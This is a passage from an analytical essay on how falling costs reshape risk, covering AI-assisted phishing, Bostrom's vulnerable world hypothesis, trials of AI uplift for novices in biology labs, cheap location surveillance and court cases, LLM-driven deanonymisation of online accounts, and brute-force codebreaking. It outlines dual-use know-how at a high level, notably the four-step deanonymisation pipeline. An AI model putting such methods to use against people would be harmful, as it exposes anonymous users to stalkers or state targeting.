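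Victims' attention is limited too. Someone who might click on a convincing fake message that comes once a month will probably learn to distrust all such messages if ten come every day. Herley describes a similar effect among mass attackers, who reduce one another's returns by competing for the same assets. If a hundredfold fall in cost also reduced the success rate tenfold, the limit in the original example would fall to $1,000 instead of $100. People would be harder to rob but would also trust genuine messages less.

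Defenders' costs are falling as well. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, a language model recognised 97 percent of 363 phishing emails. If every inbox had a filter that good and attackers could not adapt to it, the $100 limit would rise to about $3,600, which would undo much of the effect of cheaper attacks. The model flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but that sample is too small to show how often it would block real ones. BIFOLD (2026), a research institute involved in the 7,700-person trial, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to contain the damage, which would reduce what an attacker gains from each success.

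Software developers can also use AI to find flaws before criminals do. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits more capable models and better techniques for using them. But cheaper defence helps only if someone is there to use it, and the software that cheaper attacks newly expose often has nobody paid to maintain it. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the little-used Chrome add-ons, one developer fixed the problem and none of the others replied.

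It is hard to tell whether criminals have already moved towards ordinary victims. A reader of *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, an online summary of the 101-person trial, asked why scammers were not yet making full use of the method and was told it was "just a matter of time". Phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but much of that period came before capable chatbots. Francia and colleagues caution that such figures cannot show whether attacks are becoming more targeted, because each organisation counts different things. A rise in the number of victims together with a fall in the average loss would be better evidence of a move towards ordinary victims.

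## More people able to cause great harm

Many people are tempted to commit fraud, but very few want to kill strangers in large numbers. Mass killings stay rare partly because the people who want to commit them are usually not the ones who can. When a means of mass killing becomes easier to get, more people are able to use it, and eventually they may include someone who wants to.

### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb.

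Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that is as powerful as a real one but much easier to make. Even if Szilard had kept quiet about it, Bostrom argues, any inventive science student could soon have worked it out. To prevent this, governments would have had to close physics departments everywhere or confiscate the world's glass and batteries. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

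The thought experiment compares a world where the bomb is cheap with one where it is expensive, rather than following one world as the price falls. In the first world, the bomb is cheap as soon as it is discovered, so nobody has time to prepare, whereas real costs usually take years to fall. But because the weapon is the same in both worlds, the comparison isolates the effect of cost.

Bostrom uses it to introduce the hypothesis that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives are so varied that a few people would destroy civilization even if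 they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

The definition of the default condition does not mention cost, but cost affects whether a technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that the residual's actions make devastation extremely likely, as the easy-nukes case requires. It also affects how well policing works, since a force that cannot watch everyone may still be able to watch a few hundred specialists. Cost does not change the variety of human motives. Bostrom also describes dangers that need no cheap weapon, such as a world where rival nuclear powers would each gain by striking first.

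### The chance that somebody acts

Suppose N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has the same chance p of trying and succeeding in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one person does not do it is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the results are:

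| People able to do it | Chance within a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | 99.995% |

The risk rises smoothly with the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, at first almost in proportion. A society with 1,000 such people has about a 7 percent chance of a catastrophe in 70 years, while a society with a million would average one a year. To reduce its risk to that of the smaller society, the larger one would have to make each person a thousand times less likely to act and succeed.

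*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) extends the same formula over many years to estimate how long a civilization lasts if any one of N people could end it. The chance of a catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 0.7/(N × p) years, where p is each person's chance of causing one in a given year. If p is one in a million, that takes about 700 years with 1,000 such people and a little over eight months with a million.

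Sotos counts only actors who can do the whole job, including delivering the weapon. By this count, N for nuclear weapons is about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are no great secret. For biology, Sotos counted the people who published articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. There were about 1.56 million, of whom at most about 180,000 published five or more. Far fewer engineer organisms, but Sotos thinks a few innovations could soon raise N to 10,000. If p were one in ten million, the chance of a catastrophe would then reach 1 percent after about ten years. The value of p is a guess, though, and if it were a hundred times lower, reaching 1 percent would take a thousand years.

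### What the formula leaves out

People who gain an ability only because it has become easier are usually less skilled than those who already had it. When individual chances are small, the total risk is roughly 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of those chances. If 1,000 experts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and 999,000 newcomers each have a one-in-a-billion chance, the newcomers raise S from 0.001 to about 0.002. The number of people grows a thousandfold, but the yearly risk only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. It would be 63 percent if each newcomer had the same chance as an expert.

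Newcomers could also be more dangerous than experts. Sotos considers someone who learns a technique specifically to use it in an attack, and whose chance of doing so may be close to 1. Long training probably discourages such people, since few would spend ten years on a scientific career for one attack. If training takes only a few weeks, they may be among the first to enroll.

Intent may also be much rarer than ability. If one person in 100 million would attempt mass murder with a given weapon, the chance that at least one capable person would try is about 1 percent when a million people are capable and 63 percent when 100 million are. Bostrom argues that, for almost any motive, a large enough population will include somebody who has it. This is plausible, but the argument does not establish how large the population has to be.

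People's chances of success are also linked. Suppose a technique has a 10 percent chance of working, and that if it works, each of a million people has a one-in-100,000 chance of using it successfully in a year. Each person's overall chance is still one in a million, and the average is still one successful attack a year. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would be if their chances were independent, because either the technique fails for everyone or about ten attacks succeed. Imitation also links people's chances, because after one successful attack everyone would know that it could be done.

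Police and health services learn from attacks and failed attempts. A constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to 63 percent over a century, but if defenders halve the risk every year, the total never reaches 2 percent. Sotos doubts that defences against engineered diseases would improve that reliably. Researchers would have to identify the disease and find a remedy, and manufacturers might have to make billions of doses, all before it spread too far. Each new disease might need a different remedy. Society would also have to survive the early attacks to learn from them.

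The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the danger is growing. In a blog reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that nobody had produced a data series showing small groups doing more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. Asking for such data is reasonable when harms are frequent, but the lack of a trend is weaker evidence when harms are very rare. A catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 60 percent chance of not happening in 50 years.

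### Cheap DNA and scarce skill

Biology is the hardest case because diseases spread and because some of the necessary materials have become much cheaper. A single release might be enough to cause great harm. Companies that make DNA to order charged several dollars per letter of a gene in the early 2000s and as little as ten cents by 2017. That year news came out that a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had rebuilt horsepox, a smallpox relative not known to harm people, from mail-order DNA. The work reportedly cost about $100,000 and took around six months.

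The $100,000 does not include the team's existing laboratory or its years of experience with related viruses. Cheaper DNA makes only one part of the work less expensive, and the seller can still screen the order.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, scientifically trained members and a wish to kill many people. In the early 1990s it tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons but killed nobody with them. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used nerve gas and killed 13 people. Bostrom cites Aum and al-Qaeda as groups that sought biological and nuclear weapons and would probably have used them. Aum's failure with biological weapons suggests that such groups were limited more by ability than by intent.

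Many experts think such groups are held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* is a well-known statement of this argument. If this view is right, neither cheap DNA nor good written instructions will turn many novices into capable attackers.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, and can learn to carry out a whole written procedure in weeks to months. Learning to work out why an experiment has failed in a new way takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and point out that US universities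 awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. But many of those graduates learned from teachers and colleagues, whom a lone attacker may not have.

### Trials with novices

AI models already help novices a great deal with written and computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with the internet group, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The increase in the success rate is smaller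 than the increase in the odds. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 34 percent of the AI group would have, which is 3.4 times the rate.

Testing novices in a real laboratory is harder, and the early trials were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten staff with no laboratory experience, five with AI and five without, tried to make bacteria produce a particular substance. The results favoured AI, but the group was too small for a firm conclusion, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies. That paper also lists a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people, which found no evidence that AI helped.

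*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, with the developers' safety filters off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

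So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

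The trial gives each side of the dispute about tacit knowledge some support. People traditionally learn from a mentor how to grow cells without contaminating them, yet 55 percent of the novices without AI and 69 percent of those with AI managed it. But hardly anyone completed the central sequence, even though the trial provided a laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and join the steps together.

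Bad advice from the models may explain part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, 56 of the 60 people with AI who asked for materials seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 finished, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both suitable materials and a suitable method, so 41 percent of the people with a sound plan succeeded. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 would have finished if all of them had had a sound plan. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a trial today might find a larger effect.

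Evidence on newer models is still limited. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the UK institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. This does not prove that AI was responsible for their success, since five people in the Massachusetts trial succeeded without it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's new model or a rival, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the trial involved no laboratory work, covered a single virus and had one extreme result that affected the comparison. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

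These trials measure only part of p. The organisers recruit people and give them a task, so they learn how likely someone is to succeed after deciding to try, but not whether AI would persuade more people to try. A model that raised the success rate by 40 percent would raise the yearly risk by about 40 percent if the number of attempts stayed the same. If it also led ten times as many people to try, the risk would rise fourteenfold, provided the risk was small to begin with.

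### When numbers matter more than power

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths at today's population. It would take about 1,200 bombs that each killed a million people to reach that, and governments would have a chance to respond after the first few. If a single weapon could kill a billion people or more, they might not get that chance.

Bostrom compares two imaginary weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to build. If the weapon is a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities would probably escape. If it is a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few more years. The same number of people could build either weapon, so the difference in outcome comes from the weapon's power.

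The number of people able to attack matters most when a single success would be intolerable. While that number times each person's chance of success (N × p) is well below 1, doubling the number of equally dangerous people nearly doubles the chance of a catastrophe. Once N × p is above about 3, the chance is over 95 percent, so adding more people hardly changes it. With weapons that do limited damage, such as the small drones that armed groups now use, each additional attacker adds to the total harm, but defenders can learn between attacks.

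The risk depends on how many people are both willing and able to do the whole job. In the Massachusetts trial, AI helped novices get further but did not clearly help more of them finish, so the number of people who understand a method may have grown much faster than the number who can carry it out. A hundred people with training and a laboratory, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, add as much risk as a million novices who each have a one-in-ten-billion chance.

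## Surveillance when watching everyone becomes affordable

Police forces have long been able to follow almost anyone, but officers who spend a month following one person cannot follow anyone else. When watching costs almost nothing, the police no longer have to choose whom to watch, and a practice that people tolerated in a few cases can extend to everyone.

### What it costs to follow one car

Bankston and Soltani estimated what the FBI would pay to track a suspect by different methods. An agent of average experience costs about $131,000 a year and works about 2,600 hours, or $50 an hour. A car adds about $5 an hour, assuming the suspect drives a quarter of the time. Following a suspect with five agents in five cars therefore costs $275 an hour. A radio beeper needs only two agents in one car, which costs $105 an hour, plus $200 for the time agents spend installing and removing it. A GPS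 device takes as long to install and remove, but tracking with it then costs only $40 a month. The table also uses the prices phone companies charged the police for customers' locations in 2009.

| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
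| Phone location (T-Mobile) | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location (AT&T) | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location (Sprint) | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Following someone with five cars for 28 days costs 770 times as much as tracking them with a GPS device. For a single day, it costs about 28 times as much, according to Soltani's *The Cost of Surveillance*. Both figures leave out the price of equipment, which the police can reuse across many cases, and the time spent studying the results.

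When the Supreme Court ruled on GPS tracking in 2012, the FBI had about 3,000 trackers in use. Following that many people with teams of five would take 15,000 agents on duty at all times, or about 50,000 agents in total, since each works about 50 hours a week. The FBI had 13,785 agents. It therefore could not have done most of this tracking without the devices, so they expanded surveillance as well as saving money.

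### The tenfold rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a judge's warrant for a search. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has counted intrusions on a "reasonable expectation of privacy" as searches, but it has never found a single test for deciding which expectations are reasonable. Bankston and Soltani suggest using cost. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less, they would say it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and they treat cost as one factor among several.

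The rule fits the Court's early decisions. The beeper cut the cost of covert pursuit by a factor of about 2.5, and the Court let police use it on public roads without a warrant. For tracking that lasted a day or more, GPS cost at most one-eleventh as much as a beeper, and the Court treated its use as a search.

The choice of baseline can change the answer, though. Tracking a car for 12 hours costs the police $240 by GPS, $1,460 with a beeper and $3,300 with five cars. GPS is about 14 times cheaper than the cars but only six times cheaper than the beeper. Bankston and Soltani would compare it with the beeper, because that was the previous generation of technology. On that baseline, the police could track the car for almost 21 hours before GPS became ten times cheaper.

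A baseline that moves with each generation also misses gradual change. If the cost of tracking falls ninefold, from $275 an hour to about $31, the rule does not apply. Nor does it apply after a second ninefold fall, to $3.40, although tracking is then 81 times cheaper than at the start. Keeping the baseline at $275 solves this problem but creates a smaller one. After the first ninefold fall, a device only 10 percent cheaper than the last would need a warrant, even if the two were otherwise identical. Any numerical limit has this drawback, but the fixed baseline at least measures how much protection people have lost.

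Bankston and Soltani avoid one version of the problem by putting GPS and phone tracking in the same generation and comparing both with the beeper. If they compared phone tracking with GPS instead, the police could get a month of AT&T location data without a warrant, because it costs more than GPS tracking. But someone has to decide which technologies belong to the same generation, and they cannot do that from the cost figures.

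Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to privacy. T-Mobile charged the police about 93 times as much as Sprint for 28 days of tracking. If a phone company raised its fee to $20 an hour, its service would be only about five times cheaper than a beeper, and its customers would lose the rule's protection.

### From beepers to phone records

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) is the latest in a series of location-tracking cases that began with *United States v. Knotts* in 1983. In *Knotts*, the police hid a beeper in a container of chloroform and followed the car that carried it from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads, where anyone can see them. When the defendant warned that this would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen, the Court replied that "different constitutional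 principles" might apply if the police ever did that. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private home was a search, basing its decision on the place and not on the cost of the surveillance.

*United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a GPS device that the police kept on a suspect's car for 28 days. At the hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether the government could track the justices' cars for a month. The majority did not need to answer, because it decided that attaching the device was a search by trespass. *The Drug Dealer, the Narc, and the Very Tiny Constable* criticises the Court for avoiding the larger question of electronic surveillance. A trespass rule offers little protection against phone tracking, because the police can do it without touching the suspect's property.

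Five justices did address that question, in two separate opinions. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, based his argument on the high cost that had once made such long tracking rare. He did not say exactly how many days would be too many, but he said four weeks was well past the limit. Sonia Sotomayor agreed about long-term tracking but was also concerned about what short-term tracking can reveal, such as a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer.

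In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained records of the cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court adopted Alito's argument about cost and held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It also noted two differences from GPS tracking: phone companies keep such records on all their customers, and the records cover the past, so the police do not need to decide in advance whom to follow.

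The *Chatrie* case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000 and the police could not identify him. They got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. About every two minutes, Google recorded the location of users who had turned on a certain feature. It gave the police anonymous data on 19 people, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The data showed some of the nine visiting homes, a school and a hospital. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

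In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) ranks the decision among the Court's most important on the Fourth Amendment this century.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked why two hours of digital tracking should be a search when an officer could follow someone for two hours without a warrant. His question is a serious problem for the argument from cost, since using five cars for two hours costs only $550. But no team could have followed Chatrie before the robbery, because nobody suspected him yet. To get the same evidence by older methods, the police would have had to watch every place where a crime might happen, all the time. The sensible comparison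 is therefore with the cost of building the whole database, rather than the cost of the two hours the police chose to look at.

Alito dissented, partly because two hours was much shorter than the periods in the earlier cases. He also complained that the majority's test now depended on whether new technology lets the police get location information easily. The same objection applies to the tenfold rule, because digital tools make much of police work cheaper, including some that never threatened anyone's privacy.

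### Cost as an unwritten right

If high costs act as an unwritten right to privacy, as Surden argues, legislators can replace that protection with a legal one when costs fall. A warrant, for example, requires an officer to write an application and persuade a judge that a search is likely to produce evidence, which takes time even if the search itself is free. The growth in geofence warrants suggests that this work alone does not keep their number low, so the judge's standards matter as well.

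*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) argues that judges already make such corrections. Courts tend to strengthen the protection against searches when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and to weaken it when a new tool helps criminals. For example, cars gave criminals a new way to move evidence and escape, and the police may search a car without the warrant they would need for a house. Kerr compares judges to drivers who keep a constant speed in the mountains by pressing the accelerator uphill and easing off downhill. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr's recent book finds this approach among justices with opposing legal philosophies.

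Judges need a way to tell how far the balance has shifted. The law professor Paul Ohm has suggested that solving a crime should take as long today, on average, as it did in the past. Bankston and Soltani prefer to compare costs because cost is easier to measure for a single technique. Ohm's standard would also treat faster police work as a problem even when it came from better training and harmed nobody's privacy.

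One objection to relying on courts is that they act late. Kerr recommends that the Supreme Court usually wait, because judges who rule before a technology has settled are likely to make mistakes. But people have little protection in the meantime. Seven years passed between the search in *Chatrie* and the Court's decision, and the police obtained thousands of geofence warrants during that time. In July 2025 Google moved the location data from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. Google's change restored the old barrier almost a year before the Court acted, although the company could presumably reverse it.

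Courts also act unevenly. The police need a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house, but not to photograph it from a plane. In the heat-sensor case, *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court suggested that its rule might not cover devices in general public use. If so, people could lose their protection once heat sensors became cheap enough for everyone to own. The tenfold rule would instead protect people more as the price fell.

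### When criminals can afford the same tool

A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray after one brand, imitates a phone tower so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their location. Bankston and Soltani put its cost at $105 an hour, about the same as a beeper, because two agents still have to drive it around. Under the tenfold rule, it would not count as a new threat on public roads. But the $105 figure excludes the price of the device, which determines who else can own one.

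In a 2014 law review article, Stephanie Pell and Christopher Soghoian described how phone surveillance devices had spread beyond the US government. The devices exploit weaknesses in phone networks, and US agencies kept their use of them secret. When few others could afford the equipment, leaving the weaknesses unfixed gave the police a useful tool at fairly little risk to the public. As prices fell, foreign spies and criminals became able to use the same weaknesses against Americans, including government officials. Pell and Soghoian argued that preserving the tool was no longer worth the risk and that the government should get the networks fixed.

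They compared this with the early 1990s, when anyone with a suitable radio scanner could listen to mobile phone calls. Congress banned the sale of new scanners that could do this, but the calls remained unencrypted and people still owned millions of old scanners. Fixing the network would have protected callers from all of them. It would also have made interception harder for the police, so the case for a fix depends on how many other people can exploit the weakness, and it gets stronger as the equipment gets cheaper.

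### Cheap collection and scarce attention

Data is of little use if nobody has time to read it. Paying an FBI agent to spend half an hour a day reading one suspect's movements would cost $700 over 28 days, nearly three times as much as the GPS tracking. For 3,000 suspects, the reading would take 1,500 hours a day. Agencies that could afford to collect data on everyone still had to choose whose data to read. Language models can do some of this reading for much less.

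One example is working out who is behind an anonymous online account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person from the summary. It correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly declined to answer in the rest.

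Each of the agent's attempts to identify someone cost between $1 and $4. A human investigator could need hours, and even two hours at the FBI's rate would cost $100, at least 25 times as much. Lermen and colleagues note that the agent relied on clues a skilled investigator would also recognise. A government with enough investigators could already have identified many of these people, but it would have had to decide who was worth the effort.

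The people in this test had never hidden their identities, so they had probably revealed more than someone who wanted to stay anonymous. A smaller test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly. The researchers had no list of right answers, so they had to judge these matches themselves.

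They also built a system that could compare many accounts at once:

- A language model extracts clues from each person's posts, such as their job, city and interests.
- Software converts the clues into numbers and finds the accounts whose numbers are most similar.
- A model compares the closest candidates and chooses the likeliest match, if there is one.
- The system estimates its confidence in each match, so that the user can discard the doubtful ones.

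With this system, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. It found 45 percent of them at a setting where 99 percent of its answers were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent at the same accuracy, and the new system without its reasoning step found 4.4 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reasoning step, which carefully compares candidates and does work that used to need a person's attention.

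People who post more are easier to find. In a test with film discussions on Reddit, the researchers split each user's posts into two sets and tried to match them. At 90 percent accuracy, they matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A government that used such a system on everyone would also make many mistakes. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that the system would find about 35 percent of matches among a million candidates, with 90 percent of its answers correct. At those rates, a government searching for a million people, all of them among the candidates, would identify about 350,000 correctly and 39,000 incorrectly. An advertiser might accept that error rate, but it would be terrible for police looking for dissidents or criminals.

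Errors matter even more when most of the people in a search have no matching account. Lermen and colleagues suggest that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could still find 9 percent of true matches, with 90 percent of its answers correct. To do that, it could wrongly match only about one in a million of the people who had no match. The test included just 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error that rare.

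Websites could make these searches harder by limiting bulk downloads of users' posts. AI companies could also try to block them, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

US law has mostly regulated how the government collects data, and it offers less protection when the government analyses data that others have collected. Under the Supreme Court's "third-party doctrine" from the 1970s, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* made an exception for phone locations, and according to Lawfare, the second case weakened the doctrine further. But the doctrine still covers bank records. In dissent, Alito asked whether the police would now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. The majority did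 not settle the question, although such records can reveal as much about someone's life as their movements do.

Public posts are even harder to protect, because anyone may read them. A legislature could require the police to get a warrant before linking an anonymous account to a name, however they obtained the posts. That would restore some of the protection that cost used to provide against the government, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a stalker or an abusive former partner, who can also afford $4.

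## Cryptography: cheap codebreaking and cheap secrecy

Encryption can keep messages private even from someone who can afford to collect everyone's messages. It scrambles them with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read them. Cheaper computers made it easier to break old codes by trying every possible key, but they also let anyone with a personal computer use codes too strong to break that way.

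### The price of trying every key

A computer stores a key as a string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys and ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024. An attacker who tries them one by one will, on average, find the right key halfway through. If a machine tests r keys a second, the average search takes:

2^(k−1) / r seconds

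In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated what such a search would cost different attackers at late-1995 prices. A programmable chip on a $400 circuit board could test 30 million keys a second and find a 40-bit key in about five hours. If the chip ran continuously for three years, each key would cost eight cents. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so the same chip would need 65,536 times as long, or 38 years. Custom chips cost far less per key, but only attackers with large budgets could afford to have them designed and made.

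The table gives the average search time with the fastest hardware each attacker could afford, and the study's estimate of the key length needed for protection at the time.

| Attacker | Budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Bits needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Hobbyist | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
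| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

Blaze and colleagues therefore recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection in 1996. Even the intelligence agency would have needed about 70 days and $19 million to find each 75-bit key. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every 18 months, and each doubling cancels out one bit of key length, so 20 years of progress would cancel out about 14 bits. To allow for this, they recommended at least 90 bits for new systems that had to stay secure for 20 years.

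These figures assume that attackers have no faster method than trying the keys one by one. According to the study, cryptographers consider this assumption rash, and many would use keys at least twice as long as the calculation requires.

### The machine that broke DES

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has 56-bit keys. Critics estimated at the time that a $20 million machine could find one key a day. In the 1990s officials still told Congress that breaking DES was impractical, citing the four months it had taken 14,000 ordinary computers to decrypt a single message.

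The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. The machine, a personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 it won a public codebreaking contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second, according to EFF. It had tried about a quarter of the possible keys by then, so an average search would have taken almost five days.

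The method was as old as DES itself. Bruce Schneier, who had worked on the 1996 study, said the news was how cheaply such a machine could be built, not that it could be built. EFF's machine could also be used in secret, because a criminal could keep it in a locked room. The previous contest record, 39 days, was set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet. Diffie pointed out that nobody could hide such a large collaboration, so it was no use for attacking real secrets.

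EFF's machine was about 30 times slower than the 1996 study had estimated for a similar budget. But most of the budget went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus, a chip company, so a second machine would have been much cheaper. EFF also published the complete plans, which let the next builder skip most of the design work.

### Why longer keys were enough

Defenders could respond to cheaper codebreaking at very little cost. Encrypting a message with a 128-bit key usually takes only slightly more computing than with a 40-bit key, but each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every 18 months, it would take 108 years for a 128-bit key to become as cheap to break as a 56-bit key was in 1995. Users of DES could also apply it three times with three different keys. In 2001 the US government adopted a new standard with keys of at least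 128 bits.

More of the same protection was therefore enough, which supports the sceptic's view that lower costs usually increase an existing risk and that societies then adjust. But this adjustment was unusually easy, because few other defences become billions of times stronger for a small increase in cost. The stronger protection also helped only people who could replace their old encryption.

Some organisations still use Net-NTLMv1, an obsolete Windows login protocol that relies on DES. In January 2026 the security company Mandiant published tables that let anyone recover the protocol's keys in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. The protocol encrypts a number sent by the server, and an attacker can arrange for that number always to be the same. Someone can then do the search once for nearly every possible key and share the results, as SpecterOps' *Into The Rainbow* (2026)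 explains. The $600 excludes the cost of making the tables, which attackers do not have to pay. Mandiant hoped the tables would help security staff persuade their employers to stop using the protocol.

Recorded messages are even harder to protect. If someone copied an encrypted message in 1995, the sender cannot re-encrypt that copy with a longer key. It stays secret only until breaking the original encryption becomes cheap enough. That may not matter for a bank transfer, but it could matter a great deal for a medical record.

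### Free encryption and the attempt to control it

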